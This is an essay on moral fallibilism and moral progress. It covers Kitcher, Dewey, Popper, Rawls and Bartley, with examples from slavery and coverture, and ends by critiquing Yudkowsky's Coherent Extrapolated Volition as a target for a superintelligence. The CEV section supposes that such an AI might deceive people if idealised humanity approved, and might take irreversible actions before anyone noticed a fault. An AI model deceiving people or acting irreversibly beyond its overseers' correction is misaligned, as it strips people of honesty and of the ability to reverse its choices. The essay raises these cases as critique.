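The British philosopher Philip Kitcher has developed Dewey's position further. Julia Hermann reports in *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* (Justice Everywhere, 2021) that he regards morality as a "social technology", which early humans invented because people sympathise too little with one another. On his view, it has no goal set in advance, and people will keep developing it for as long as they exist. He rejects what he calls the Discovery View, on which people make moral progress by finding truths that do not depend on human minds.

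Kitcher, in *Moral progress* (2021), describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to", which people make by overcoming the problems of their present situation. Engineers can build a better lamp without knowing what a perfect lamp would be. Similarly, one marriage law can be better than another even if no law is the best possible, just as one number can be larger than another although there is no largest number. This answers the common objection that progress needs a destination.

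According to Rottschaefer (2012), Kitcher considered the idea that changes are progressive if they produce preferences that would endure in the limit, but rejected it because he could find no way of picking out the right preferences without circularity. For example, some preferences might endure only because a government suppressed every alternative. To exclude them, a person must already know which changes in preference are improvements, and the definition was supposed to explain that.

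Kitcher therefore defined truth in terms of progress. According to a review of his earlier book, *The Ethical Project*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he counts as ethical truths the maxims that people acquire in progressive changes and keep through an indefinite series of further ones. This closely resembles Peirce's definition, except that a maxim has to survive improvement rather than investigation. This lets Kitcher say that some rules, such as the one against slavery, might survive every later improvement while much of the rest of morality keeps changing.

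The review asks whether there is a "sleight of hand" in this. Kitcher judges changes by how well they serve morality's functions, such as making people more responsive to one another, but a code that serves these functions well is not obviously right. The functions can also conflict. A strict code might keep the peace in a village by silencing people who would be heard under a gentler one. Anyone who calls the gentler code an improvement has already decided that hearing people matters more than peace. Rottschaefer would add a modest form of moral realism to Kitcher's account because he thinks it helps explain why ethical progress happens.

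Kitcher's best answer is that the people affected should decide what the problem is and whether a change has solved it. He recommends conversations that include everyone's perspective, in which people exchange arguments and also try to share one another's feelings. He wants this method used in practice, and Justice Everywhere reports that he praised the French Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start. He also thinks that past progress, including the expansion of opportunities for women, could have been faster with this method. His answer works well for coverture, since wives would have had a say. But it assumes that including people is better than excluding them, and a villager who puts peace first may not accept that.

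The table sets out what each philosopher's position implies for moral questions.

| | Is there an endpoint? | Could people reach it? | Could they recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Yes, he hoped, for every clear question | In principle, but perhaps never in fact | No, because everyone might agree on something false |
| Misak | Yes, wherever some belief would survive all further inquiry | Yes, and people may already hold such beliefs | No, because they cannot hear every future argument |
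| Popper | Yes for facts, and by analogy for standards | Yes, possibly without knowing it | No, because there is no test of truth |
| Rawls | Perhaps one, perhaps several | Doubtful, though people can get closer | Probably not |
| Dewey | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Kitcher | No, though some rules may last | Does not arise | Does not arise |

### Could one principle cover every change?

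A doctor who prescribes 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight gives a child a larger dose as the child grows, but the rule stays the same. A critic of Dewey and Kitcher can say that morality works the same way. Suppose the correct principle is to choose the property law that does most for the well-being of everyone affected, counting each person equally. That principle might favour one law where families farmed together and another where wives earned wages in towns, so Parliament would have to change the law even though the principle never changed.

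The critic can deal with new ideas as easily as new circumstances. When somebody invents the marriage settlement, people have one more option to compare by the same principle. Dewey also can't object to general principles as such, because he compared moral rules to laws of physics and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowed general value judgments about problems that recur in many situations. Richardson credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill with showing that people need abstract principles even though they always deliberate in a particular context.

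Dewey could reply that people also have to revise how much weight they give to different values. In his example, a man with a job interview has to decide afresh how much style matters in a suit. But a rule might specify how much style matters for interviews, for weddings and for gardening. Dewey would say that nobody can write out such a rule beforehand, because the next occasion may have features that nobody has thought of. He is right, but this shows only that nobody could state the whole rule, which a fallibilist who believes in a final answer can accept.

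Dewey's better argument is that people also revise their descriptions of a problem. To count everybody equally, we first have to decide who is affected and how. A lawyer in 1765 who thought of husband and wife as one person would have counted one interest where reformers later counted two. He could have applied the principle conscientiously all his life without noticing anything wrong.

The critic will say that a husband and wife were always two people and that the lawyer made a mistake. She is surely right about coverture. But to protect her principle against every such correction, she has to make it more and more general, until it requires only that people do what is best in the circumstances, correctly described. Nobody will ever need to revise that principle, because it rules nothing out. A principle definite enough to settle a dispute, such as counting everyone's well-being equally,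 has serious rivals, and people might one day find good reason to prefer one of them.

Some principles are both definite and hard to imagine revising. For example, it is wrong to torture people for amusement, and neither new circumstances nor a better description seems likely to change that. So Dewey's reply does not prove that there are no final moral principles. It is strongest against principles meant to settle how people should weigh many different goods against one another.

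Dewey also points out that people's ways of living shape their judgments. Suppose the unchanging principle is that a couple should adopt whatever arrangement they would approve of after living with it. Couples may come to approve of sharing their property or of keeping it separate, depending on which they do. Both arrangements then satisfy the principle, so it stays the same without giving one answer.

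An unchanging principle would not guarantee a final answer. Euclid showed how to find a new prime number from any list of primes: multiply them together, add one, and any prime that divides the result will be missing from the list. The method never changes, but there is no last prime to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dewey resisted turning his method of inquiry into a fixed criterion of value. He could keep the same method for ever and still deny that it leads to a final answer. Kitcher could say the same of his inclusive conversations.

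### Would fully informed people agree?

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith has defended the opposite expectation. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and reasons well, which for Smith includes making her desires coherent and unified, much as a Rawlsian does with principles and judgments. He thought moral claims could be true only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation.

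Smith drew his evidence for convergence partly from how people argue. They usually expect that the other person could come to see the point, and they are often right. Societies that were once deeply divided over slavery and the rights of women now largely agree, and argument played some part in this. Where people still disagree, one side may be deferring to a religious authority rather than thinking the question through. Smith accepted that convergence might fail, in which case there would be no moral facts of the kind people suppose there are.

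Changing circumstances are no problem for his view, because the fully rational self gives advice about the situation the actual person is in. In an example he used, a squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that he will hit his opponent with his racket if he goes to shake hands. His fully rational self would be calm enough to shake hands, but would want the angry player to leave the court.

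The same feature answers Dewey's objection to skipping to the end of inquiry. An adviser with nothing left to learn can still want someone else to keep learning, as a teacher who knows the solution may want her pupil to find it himself.

A more serious objection concerns character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories that define a person's good by her informed desires improve her knowledge and reasoning but leave her character unchanged. Dewey thought character mattered too, and that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. A selfish man who learned all the facts might just become better at getting his own way. Smith would have to say that the man's desires could not be fully coherent, perhaps because he can find no relevant difference between his own interests and other people's. But a man can consistently care most about his own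 interests because they are his, so Smith needs a very demanding idea of coherence.

The history of moral agreement gives Smith some support. The measurements of light in Peirce's example confirm one another because they use largely independent methods. Moral agreement is less independent, since countries copy one another's laws, and most people who now think wives should own property grew up where wives already did. But the reformers also had to persuade men who gained from coverture, so agreement did not simply follow self-interest. That is a reason to expect fully informed people to agree that a wife may own her wages. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to agree on how far a couple should value independence above sharing, a question on which neither side seems to have missed a fact.

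## If everything can be revised, what stays fixed, and can provisional values bind?

Even if moral questions have no final answers, people need some basis for choosing between the answers they have. The sailors on Neurath's ship can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can hardly stop making repairs and still have a ship. Dewey, Rawls and Popper each relied on something that his own theory makes hard to question, so each may have made an exception to his own advice.

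### What each philosopher relied on

Anyone who tests Dewey's method of inquiry has to use it, but he did not think this was a problem. In his *Logic* he described logic as inquiry into inquiry, meaning that people find better methods by seeing where earlier ones went wrong. For example, doctors learned to give some patients in a trial a placebo because patients often improve whatever they take. Any particular rule of method can change in this way. But people could hardly learn from experience that they should not learn from experience, so Dewey's method as a whole is about as safe from refutation as his ideal of growth.

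Rawls's theory starts from the idea that citizens are free and equal, which he took from the public culture of democratic societies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he wrote that a theory of justice cannot construct everything and needs some material to begin with. He thought citizens are free partly because each of them can form and revise a view of what makes a life good. The people behind the veil of ignorance cannot reject this starting idea, because Rawls designed the veil to express it. A reader can still reject it, as she can any of Rawls's provisional fixed points, but she would then have little reason to care what people behind the veil would choose.

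The legal philosopher Svein Eng argues that the method of reflective equilibrium cannot justify the choice of itself. Suppose a woman uses the method to choose between it and following scripture, and finds that the method fits her considered judgments better. A believer who follows scripture never agreed that fit with considered judgments was the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply, that the method is only what remains once people accept that nobody can say in advance what counts as a good justification. This makes the method more modest, but it still favours people who trust their own reflection over people who defer to an authority.

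Popper relied on institutions through which people can find and remove errors. *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* (Shearmur, 2023) explains that he cared less about who should rule than about how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and that he valued democracy as a way of changing governments without violence. People can reform any particular institution, and Shearmur thinks some need it, because ordinary citizens have few ways to turn their complaints into criticism that policymakers must answer. But the aim of correcting errors is not open to revision in the same way. *Open Society Unresolved* (Royer and Matei, 2023) describes the open society as one in which every solution is tentative, but adds that Popper thought it stood for openness, tolerance and plurality, and regarded people who reject these values as its enemies.

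### Bartley and the choice for reason

Popper saw the difficulty most clearly in his own position. He began by rejecting what he called uncritical rationalism, the principle that people should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience supports. The principle itself has no such support, so anyone who follows it has to discard it.

Popper proposed a more modest rationalism, but he admitted that it too rested on a choice, since arguments cannot move people who haven't already chosen to take arguments seriously. In 1945 he called this choice "an irrational faith in reason". He defended it on moral grounds, because he believed that people who rely on emotion and passion instead will end up settling their disputes with violence.

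His student Bartley thought this conceded too much. Bartley had studied religious philosophy, where defenders of faith argued that everyone has to start from some commitment. If rationalists begin with a leap of faith, they have no grounds to object when a Christian, or anyone else, makes a different one. Bartley called this the *tu quoque* ("you too") argument.

In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley replied that rationalists should stop asking for justification altogether. A person holds a position rationally if she keeps it open to criticism and it survives severe examination, even if she cannot justify it. The old rationalism failed its own test because it required proof and nobody could prove it. Bartley's version requires openness to criticism and is itself open to criticism, so it can meet its own standard. A believer who refuses to hear objections to his starting point does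 not meet that standard. Bartley called his position comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism.

Popper moved some way towards him. According to Taliga (2026), in *On Comprehensively Critical Rationalism, Relativism, and Fake Criticism*, later editions of *The Open Society* replaced the phrase about an irrational decision with one about an "(at least tentative) act of faith". Cornelissen suggests that Popper need not have called the choice irrational. People can act thoughtfully without putting their reasons into words. Most people never decide to be reasonable, since they learn as children to ask for and give reasons, long before they could wonder whether to.

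### The logical objections

Bartley himself set out the best-known objection to his view, which he developed from the work of the philosopher John Post. It concerns two claims:

- A: All positions are open to criticism.
- B: A is open to criticism.

Suppose a critic shows that B is false. A implies B, so she has also shown that A is false. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising it, so A was open to criticism and B is true. So nobody can show that B is false. B therefore seems closed to criticism, in which case A is false.

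Taliga answers that a person can criticise a claim without succeeding, so someone can argue against B even though her argument will fail. This seems right, because if "open to criticism" meant "capable of being shown to be false", no true statement could be open to criticism, and fallibilists never meant that. Armando Cíntora, a critic of Bartley's position, accepts the point in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (2024). The paradox disappears, but Bartley's claim is now weaker than it seemed, because almost anyone can let other people argue with him. Cíntora quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who complained that there is little point in calling every position criticisable without saying what the criticism might look like.

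*A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* (Hauptli, 1991) raises a different problem. Bartley had compared his rationalist to a democracy that can vote to abolish itself, since she too might be argued out of her position. Hauptli argues that she is supposed to accept every criticism tentatively, in case a later one overturns it. But if a criticism persuades her to give up criticising, she will not examine it again. So either she accepts one criticism permanently, or she never really let anyone argue her out of rationalism.

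The dilemma is less damaging than Hauptli thinks. A member who resigns from a club whose rules allow it does not break those rules, even though she no longer has to follow them. Similarly, a rationalist can keep her position open to criticism for as long as she holds it, and what she does after giving it up is not a failure of that position. But Hauptli is right that some changes of mind remove the means of reversing them, and anyone who values correction has a reason to be particularly careful about those.

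Cíntora objects that people can criticise the value of argument but cannot revise it, because they would need arguments to show that it was worthless. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, replies that assuming a claim cannot help to prove it, but one can properly assume a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. So people can use reason to attack the use of reason. For example, a doctor might find from her records that she diagnosed some illnesses better when she trusted her first impression than when she reasoned about it. She would then have a good argument for relying less on argument in those cases. It is much harder to imagine anyone rejecting all reasoning at once in this way, since she would lose her grounds for the conclusion as she reached it. Taliga accepts this kind of limit when he writes that people can criticise everything, but only piecemeal.

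Cíntora also worries that Bartley's position is too permissive. He imagines a creationist who answers every scientific objection to a literal reading of Genesis by inventing a new assumption. The creationist can then say that, by his own standards, his belief has survived severe criticism. Taliga calls this fake criticism, because the creationist never tries to find out whether he is wrong. Real criticism requires certain values, such as a concern for truth and justice, and the habit of putting an opponent's view in its strongest form before attacking it. Taliga thinks people can criticise these values too, with the same kinds of argument that count against any other moral standard.

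Taliga's answer is convincing about the creationist, but it changes Bartley's position. The rationalist now needs a set of moral values before she can criticise anything, although she may revise them one at a time. Joseph Agassi accepted a more modest rationality. He thought that giving up proof already lowers the standard, and that this is better than keeping the old standard and adding one irrational axiom. Bartley can answer the *tu quoque* argument, because a rationalist does not have to place any belief beyond criticism. But he has no argument that would oblige an indifferent person to become a rationalist, as Popper recognised from the start.

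### Why the wrongness of slavery stays settled

A fallibilist has to grant that she might be mistaken even in thinking that slavery is wrong, but this gives her no reason to oppose it half-heartedly. The possibility of error applies to every course of action, including doing nothing, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. If "I might be wrong" were a reason for an abolitionist to stop campaigning, it would be just as good a reason for a slaveholder to free his slaves. The fallibilist has to go by the reasons that do favour one side, and these are overwhelmingly against slavery.

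Courts do not grant a prisoner a new trial just because juries sometimes convict innocent people, since that possibility applies to every conviction. He has to produce something about his own case, such as a witness the jury never heard. Peirce made a similar point in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), writing that merely turning a statement into a question does not give anybody a real doubt. The American philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds that people should not give up initially credible beliefs "without reason".

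A serious reason to reopen the question of slavery would have to be about slavery in particular, and one that slavery's opponents had not already answered. One such reason would be evidence against a fact on which their case depended. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed to have such evidence when they said that enslaved people could not look after themselves and were better off with masters. Many people who escaped, including the writer and orator Frederick Douglass, were clear evidence against this, so someone who repeats the claim today is not offering a new reason.

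Another serious reason for doubt would be an argument whose premises people are more certain of than they are that slavery is wrong. A philosopher might describe an imaginary society in which slavery produces the greatest total happiness, and conclude that slavery would be right there. Most people would reasonably give up the principle that only happiness matters before accepting that conclusion. It is hard to think of a more convincing premise.

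Slaveholders were also confident, and many thought the question was settled in their favour. But their view had survived partly because they silenced the people who could best criticise it. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and Southern courts generally did not let them testify against white people. Abolitionists had to argue in public against rich and powerful opponents. Whether a belief has faced criticism therefore matters, as well as how strongly people hold it. This is also what Bartley meant by requiring a position to survive severe examination.

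How firmly a person should act also depends on the consequences of being wrong. If abolition had been a mistake, slaveholders would have lost labour they were entitled to, which a government could have compensated them for. Britain voted £20 million in compensation to its slave owners in 1833. If slavery is wrong, slaveholders deprived enslaved people of most of the control over their own lives, and nobody can give that back.

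The judgment that slavery is wrong can be settled while many other questions about it stay open. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, makes an exception for the punishment of crimes, and Americans still argue about whether it should. Philosophers also disagree about whether slavery is wrong because of the suffering it causes or because nobody should own a person, however kindly. They can change their minds about this without becoming any less sure that slavery is wrong.

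### Moral certainty

Some philosophers object to calling such a question open in any sense. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent man judicially executed, because "he shows a corrupt mind". Others, following Wittgenstein, hold that some moral certainties are too basic to argue about, since people need them to understand moral words at all. Cornelissen cites a related point by the philosopher Arnold Burms, that a person has to know what it is to respond to someone in distress before she can care about reducing suffering in general, so her response cannot be derived from a theory about suffering.

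Douglass made this objection in an 1852 speech about the Fourth of July. He asked whether he had to prove that an enslaved man was a man, and told his audience that "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed".

Anscombe and Douglass are right about how people should behave. A man who weighs the advantages of buying a slave has already gone wrong, even if he decides against it. Debating whether a group of people should be free can insult and endanger them. A fallibilist can agree with this, because a person can think a belief might be mistaken without treating its opposite as an option.

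This does not mean that moral certainties can't be mistaken. People who could not imagine a wife owning property were certain too, and their certainty probably felt to them much as ours does to us. Neither coverture nor slavery would have ended if no one had questioned what seemed certain. Surely the certainty behind coverture was only prejudice and the certainty that slavery is wrong is moral insight, but we need reasons to tell them apart. Douglass gave one in the same speech when he pointed out that Southern laws punished enslaved people for their crimes, which lawmakers could hardly have done unless they thought enslaved people were responsible human beings.

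So Anscombe and the fallibilist would mostly behave alike. They would differ if somebody produced a really new argument. The fallibilist would think that someone should study it and that the law should stay the same in the meantime.

### Protecting some rules so that others can change

Popper believed that people who want to keep their rules open to revision must defend some of them firmly. In a note to *The Open Society*, reprinted as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, he described a paradox of freedom. If nothing restrains anyone, the strong are free to enslave the weak, so unlimited freedom produces very little freedom.

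The paradox of tolerance is similar. If a tolerant society tolerates people who are trying to destroy it, they may succeed, and tolerance will disappear with it. Popper was more cautious about suppressing such people than those who often cite him online in favour of censorship. The longer extract in *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015) includes his statement that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be unwise "as long as we can counter them by rational argument". He claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue and turn to violence instead. Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, argues that Popper did not advocate censorship and notes that he hardly returned to the subject.

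Popper's position is consistent, since he would let people express almost any opinion and would use force mainly against those who stop others from answering. Its weakness is practical, because a government has to judge when argument has failed, and governments often decide that their critics are beyond reason. Popper's fallibilism is a reason to distrust that judgment, so the right he claimed to use force is safest when independent courts set its limits.

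Democracy raises the same difficulty, because a majority can vote to end it. James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, quoted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), trace Popper's concern to the Reichstag's vote to hand power to Hitler's cabinet. Popper wrote in *The Open Society* that democrats should normally accept majority decisions and work to reverse those they think are wrong. He added that they need not accept a majority's right to destroy the means of reversing its decisions, and that they may keep fighting tyranny whatever the vote. He admitted that no method of preventing tyranny is foolproof.

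Rawls protected more from political change than Popper did. In *Political Liberalism* he argued that a democratic society should take certain matters out of the hands of majorities. His examples included equal liberty of conscience and the rejection of slavery, which he thought citizens could reasonably regard as settled once and for all. This is compatible with his claim that every conviction is open to revision, because a philosopher may ask whether an argument for slavery has any merit even if a legislature has no power to act on it.

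Rawls also held that free and equal citizens should not have basic rights only for as long as a majority allows, a reason that Popper's argument does not supply. Popper's argument supports free speech and fair elections because they help people find their mistakes. It also supports a ban on slavery, since enslaved people cannot safely object to anything. But Rawls's reason would protect a prisoner from torture whether or not he has anything useful to tell his rulers.

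Constitutions put this idea into practice by making some rules harder to change than others. Congress can repeal an ordinary American law by majority vote if the president agrees. A constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can block one. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, but no amendment may touch the principles of human dignity and democracy, because the drafters had seen the Nazis dismantle democracy under the previous constitution. Some designers of AI systems have likewise proposed protecting a small core of rules while leaving the rest open to change.

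People can make a rule hard to change without thinking it infallible. They may protect it because they distrust themselves, and expect that a frightened or angry majority will one day want to do something it cannot undo. Too much protection may force them to wait years to improve a good rule, but with too little they may lose both the rule and the freedom to ask for it back.

But people who decide what to protect can also make mistakes or serve their own interests. The American Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit the import of slaves. In 1861, as Southern states were leaving the Union, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments giving it power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Its supporters tried to entrench a rule, as the German drafters later did, and the difficulty of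 changing either rule would not have shown which group was right.

These rules differ in how they affect the people who might object to them. Free speech and elections help even their opponents make their case, whereas slavery silenced the people it harmed. That is a good reason to entrench free speech and elections and never slavery, but it does not settle every case. A protected right to property, for example, may give some people the independence to criticise their government and give others the money to drown out their critics.

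Shearmur thinks there is also a case for entrenching some factual theories in institutions, although he says that Popper would not have welcomed the deference to experts this requires. Experts may know that a policy cannot work, for reasons most voters cannot judge. Voters may demand something impossible if institutions ignore the experts, but nobody will notice the experts' mistakes if institutions follow them without question. He therefore wants experts to explain their claims to the public and answer its questions. Moral rules need something similar, so judges who apply an entrenched clause should have to explain its purpose, so that people can tell when it no longer serves it.

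The German Basic Law forbids amendments to its core principles, so parliament cannot abolish democracy by amending it. But under its last article, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. The drafters protected those principles without claiming that their constitution was final.

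## What does an AI aimed at extrapolated values fix, and is that a mistake?

The Basic Law is a constitution that allows for its own replacement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would start with a procedure for working out what humanity would want after reflection, and that procedure could be replaced if humanity turned out to want a different one. Yudkowsky didn't discuss how to build such a machine. He left in a passage he no longer agreed with, to show that he was still working on the problem.

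### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky distinguished a person's decision from their volition. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for A. His decision is to take A, but his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must do it to stop Steve from hurting people. Suppose an AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. To reach this conclusion, the AI has to work out which of his desires Fred would want to keep, as well as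 what facts he is missing.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to everyone. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people develop in one another's company, and someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell might turn out very differently.

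*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, restates the proposal as an AI that would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The page recommends this target only to developers who are extremely confident they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal, and does not recommend it for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

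The AI would model each person's mind and estimate what she would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or growing up for fifty years. Yudkowsky thought perfect prediction was impossible, so the AI would give a range. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposal. He also wanted it to track "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need a long education before he understood why he shouldn't kill Steve. A very distant version of Fred might want things that the present Fred couldn't understand.

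### Everyone alive today

CEV starts from every living human, including infants and members of uncontacted tribes. It leaves out animals and the dead, but the AI would protect animals if enough people would, on reflection, care strongly about them. Arbital argues that this is safer than giving animals a say from the start, because including them would be hard to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

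Yudkowsky defended including everyone with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what they would advise an atheist to do in their position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need a rule that could rescue him from errors he can't see. The best advice they can give him is to consult what everyone would want on reflection, and they have the same reason to do so themselves. The argument will persuade only people who already suspect they might be wrong, as Yudkowsky more or less admitted when he called such terrorists extraordinary.

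Choosing whom to include is less neutral than it looks. A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists other possible rules, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious one to agree on. Still, counting everyone has an advantage over the way most laws have been made. For example, a system built this way in 1765 would have counted English wives equally with Blackstone.

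When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Where people would not agree, the AI should leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. Similarly, it might secure a wife's right to her wages but leave couples to decide how much to share.

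Yudkowsky expected much agreement, because many disputes depend on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should fail visibly and shut down. Its designers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but they shouldn't try many, because they would be tempted to stop at the one whose results they liked.

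Yudkowsky was also worried that people might agree on something terrible. Perhaps 80 per cent of humanity would, even on reflection, allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters wouldn't be the victims. He refused to rule this out by writing in a list of rights, because he said that if he listed ten he would get at least three wrong. Arbital suggests a check. The AI also extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project and gives them a yes or no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. This makes a terrible outcome less likely, but it gives a veto only to the small group of contributors.

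### The argument from fallibility

Yudkowsky's case for CEV depends on moral fallibilism. He complained that others who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if their principles were wrong. People once regarded slavery as normal, and he thought later generations might find something ordinary today just as bad.

Arbital's example is someone who wants an AI to promote liberal democratic values. If more discussion led her to amend her definition of those values slightly, she would hardly want the AI to hold her to the first version for a million years. The ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. They could have avoided this by noticing that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and telling the AI to follow the kinds of change that count as improvement. The AI would then need to know what improvement involves,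 such as learning new facts or considering more arguments, but not which values would result.

This is a good argument against writing a finished list of values into a powerful machine, but it also applies to the description of reflection. A person who would later want to amend her definition of democracy might also want to amend her definition of "thinking faster" or "a valid argument". Whether CEV deals with this depends on which parts of it stay fixed.

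### The outcome, the procedure and the standard

Nobody using CEV writes down the outcome beforehand, but in one sense it might already be fixed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats what is right, for a given person at a given moment, as whatever an extrapolation from her present mind would produce. It compares this to the number of apples on a table. She can miscount them, and a pill that changed her opinion would not change the number. Likewise, a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right. On this theory there is a right answer that nobody can certify, a position Misak or Popper would recognise. But two people's extrapolations may give different answers, so the theory doesn't guarantee one right answer for everyone.

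In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions people have not yet made, and that the AI should leave those options open. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the answer to some questions is that people should choose for themselves. Even then, an AI that acts on its answers will do some things nobody can reverse, and people who later reach the same view will find the outcome fixed in practice.

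The procedure is designed to be open to change. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what solution people want rather than to be the solution. In a June 2004 mailing list message, he wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition might change its own workings or write some program that was not a Friendly AI at all.

Yudkowsky was also wary of rules that would be hard to remove. He rejected an AI that gave each individual their own wish, because its designers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. People could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. At first he wanted the AI to require more agreement for more specific actions. He later worried this would make the procedure too hard to improve, because people who wanted to abolish the rule of compromise would have to compromise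 over how to abolish it. Democracies usually make their most basic rules the hardest to change, whereas Yudkowsky wanted compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules.

An AI can replace its procedure completely and still preserve an early mistake, because the old procedure determines what replaces it. Suppose programmers in 1765 had followed Blackstone and treated a married couple as one person. To find out whether husband and wife should count as two, the AI would consult the couple's extrapolated will, which it would probably have modelled on the husband. He might correct the error if he knew more and cared about his wife, but she would depend on him being wise enough to see it. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't much mind so long as the world was a good place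 to live.

The standard of idealisation is the hardest to leave open. People can't ask what they would mean by wisdom if they were wiser without already having some idea of wisdom. Yudkowsky's solution was to start by giving a person more knowledge and faster thought, ask what the improved person means by wisdom, and use her answer in the next round. People could then revise the standard, but it would always have developed "from the foothills of your current self".

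Even "knew more" involves a choice of values. Arbital points out that a person's mind might be changed by a rotating spiral pattern that interferes with her brain. The AI has to tell valid arguments from things that merely alter opinions, and somebody has to give it a first idea of the difference. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, adds that CEV builds in accuracy and competence but not honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people. The paper proposes a minimum of honesty and lawful behaviour that even extrapolated wishes could not override.

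Starting from some standard is not in itself a mistake, because Dewey, Rawls and Popper each needed one too. But someone testing Dewey's method can stop and think again, whereas a superintelligence may act on its standard before anyone notices a fault in it. None of the three discussed extrapolated volition, so the following objections apply their views to it.

### Living with a value before judging it

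Dewey held that people test a value judgment by living with the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought argument alone could at best make such a judgment plausible. An extrapolation of people's values is an elaborate argument about what they would like if they tried it, so a Deweyan would treat the extrapolation as a proposal for people to test, however well the AI had reasoned.

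CEV's defenders can reply that the AI would model experience as well as argument. Yudkowsky was describing a simulated life when he imagined watching what somebody thought after fifty more years of growing up. An AI could in principle model one couple who held their property separately and another who shared it, and compare what each couple thought of their marriage.

But a simulation detailed enough to show what living that way is like may contain people who are actually living that way. Some of them would have unhappy marriages, and the AI would have harmed them in order to learn. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating conscious beings and admitted that this restriction might bias the results. With a cruder simulation, the AI is predicting how a life would go, and Dewey wanted people to test such predictions. Crude predictions are often good enough. People know they would regret drinking poison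 without having to try it, and Dewey let people reason from similar cases. But crude predictions are least reliable about ways of living that nobody has tried, which is where people would have the most to learn from the AI.

Dewey also denied that information can ever be complete. Arbital's definition avoids part of this objection because it covers only what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, which is a great deal but not everything. But the answer may then change when the AI learns something important or people imagine a new way of living. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from choosing a target and finding out what people want. An AI that had solved both of those problems would still have to notice when people's values changed.

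Dewey objected to skipping to the end because people lose something if somebody else does their learning for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fully informed people don't desire more information. A person who consults her fully informed self is therefore consulting someone who no longer wants to learn, and Dewey counted learning as part of living well. Suppose a young couple could learn on their wedding day which arrangements they would settle on after twenty years. They would avoid some quarrels, but much of what they value in those arrangements might come from having worked them out together, and the same rules might suit them badly without that history.

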